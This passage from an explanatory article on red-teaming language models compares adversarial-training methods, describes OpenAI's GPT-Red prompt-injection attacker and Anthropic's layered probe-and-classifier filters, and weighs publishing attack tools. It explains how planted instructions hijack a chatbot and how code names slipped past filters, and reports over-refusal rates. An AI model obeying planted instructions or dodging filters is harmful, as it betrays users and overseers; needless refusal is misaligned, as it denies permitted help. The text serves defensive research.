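| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 82.8% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 81.2% | 94.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 31.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 21.2% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

AdvGame stopped the most attacks. AdvGRPO looks like the better compromise on XSTest, where AdvGame refused almost one in five requests. On the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, however, AdvGame refused only half as many as AdvGRPO with the larger attacker. How often a method wrongly refuses therefore depends on the kind of harmless request, and a single test can misrank two methods for a particular product.

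The larger attacker produced a safer target. But both attackers increasingly used just a few ways of framing a request, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this is why the targets remained weak against familiar hand-written jailbreaks. Adding randomness to the choice of tokens didn't solve the problem, and the researchers propose rewarding new strategies instead.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used joint training on a much larger scale, mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. At the museum, someone might add a comment to an exhibit's web page telling the chatbot to reveal the secret. When a visitor asks about the exhibit, the chatbot reads the page and may follow the instruction.

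In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) give their attacker a task, a target and one place where it may write, such as a single search result. The attacker tries drafts on the target, studies the responses and submits a final version. It earns a reward if the planted instruction works and follows the rules about what a real attacker could change. The target earns a reward for ignoring the instruction and finishing its original task.

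In early trials with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The team then trained it against many targets with different strengths, so it had to look for each target's particular weaknesses. In a trial with nine targets, attacks found against one did not always work on the others.

The finished attacker reliably broke OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that in a copy of a public competition it found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Some of that lead comes from trying drafts on the target, since GPT-5.5, with no special training, also became a considerably better attacker when it could do this. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

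OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. For one test, it trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and held out the stronger half. It also held out whole datasets and one entire domain, coding agents. The museum could do the same by retraining on questions about three of its secrets and testing on the fourth. Across OpenAI's held-out sets, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks. It failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in a chat message, so here too the result depends heavily on the test. OpenAI also found no increase in wrong refusals, but its announcement gives no figures.

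GPT-Red also practised on ordinary jailbreaks, with two rules that would suit any attacker writing attack questions. The program rejects prompts that already contain the harmful content and only ask for it to be translated or reworked, which blocks the repetition trick that trained investigators discovered. It also rejects prompts that don't look like a plausible conversation. But there was less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, and the main tests of GPT-5.6 measured only prompt injection, so they don't show how well it resists attack questions.

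Gains may be smaller on attack questions. A chatbot can learn never to obey instructions it finds on a web page, but it is supposed to help the visitors who ask it questions, so it has to judge each question by its content. Training against many targets and testing on whole held-out categories should still be useful.

### Safeguards outside the model

A developer can also put a filter around the model instead of changing it. Anthropic's earlier filters checked prompts and replies separately. If a visitor asks "Is it behind the ship's clock?" and the chatbot answers "Yes", only the two messages together reveal the secret. Anthropic reports that attackers exploited a similar weakness in its own system by getting the model to use innocent code names for dangerous chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore introduced a classifier that checks each reply together with the preceding conversation.

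A classifier works better against fluent attack questions than perplexity filters or SmoothLLM do, because it can detect when the user would get harmful information, even if the question is worded ordinarily.

Running a second language model on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so the final system starts with a check that takes much less. As the protected model processes each token, it produces internal values called activations. A linear probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The system averages the estimates over neighbouring tokens, so one odd token can't trigger it. About 5.5% of traffic looks suspicious enough to go to a second classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

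Human testers attacked four versions of the model. The table shows how many attacks got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and gives costs relative to the first version.

| Version | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Question and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
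| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final version is well established to need less computation, but more than 1,700 hours of testing have not established that it is more secure than the second version. If the two were equally secure, testers would still have had an almost even chance of finding no more than one serious attack in 198,000 attempts. Experts outside the bounty programme did find attacks on the third version that worked on all the questions, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

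The refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. If 1% of requests concerned chemistry or biology and these accounted for all the refusals, 5% of those requests would be refused. Refusals could plausibly be concentrated in this way, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. The 0.05% rate is also not comparable with the rates Gupta and colleagues report, because their tests include requests designed to be confusing.

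Attack questions can help repair a filter as well as a model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* proposes automated red teaming as a source of better training data. Retraining the filter doesn't change how the model answers when the filter lets a reply through, so the side effects are easier to contain. However, the filter covers only the subjects it was built for.

### Whether to publish attack tools and questions

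OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that attackers can't use its ability to find weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, puts this more strongly, saying the company considers the model too dangerous for anyone else to use. Because OpenAI withholds GPT-Red, outsiders can't reproduce the comparison with human testers or try it on other companies' models.

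OpenAI published GPT-Red's training method and a selection of its attacks. Other developers can use these, while an attacker would still need a great deal of computing power to build an equivalent system. Keeping individual attacks secret may achieve less, because another team independently discovered one of GPT-Red's most effective types of attack.

Smaller organisations depend on public tools. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, explains how to test a model with Nvidia's open-source program. A museum could run this program, but it could not train its own GPT-Red. Researchers also need to share attackers to compare methods fairly. Bullwinkel and colleagues could compare their attacker with a rival, SEMA, under the same conditions because SEMA's creators supplied the trained models. Bullwinkel and colleagues released no new datasets and redacted their examples of successful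 attacks. Tan and colleagues also promise not to release attack prompts or models in a way that makes misuse easy, but they published their code and the instructions for their attacker.

Publishing attack questions requires more caution than publishing the algorithm that generates them, because anyone can paste a question into a chat window. The developer of a hosted model can fix a weakness before the questions become public, but copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded will keep it. Public questions also lose their value as tests once developers train on them, which is a reason to keep some private even when misuse is unlikely. Researchers can publish the algorithm, the judge and the success rates, and share the full set of questions with affected developers and others who need to check the results.
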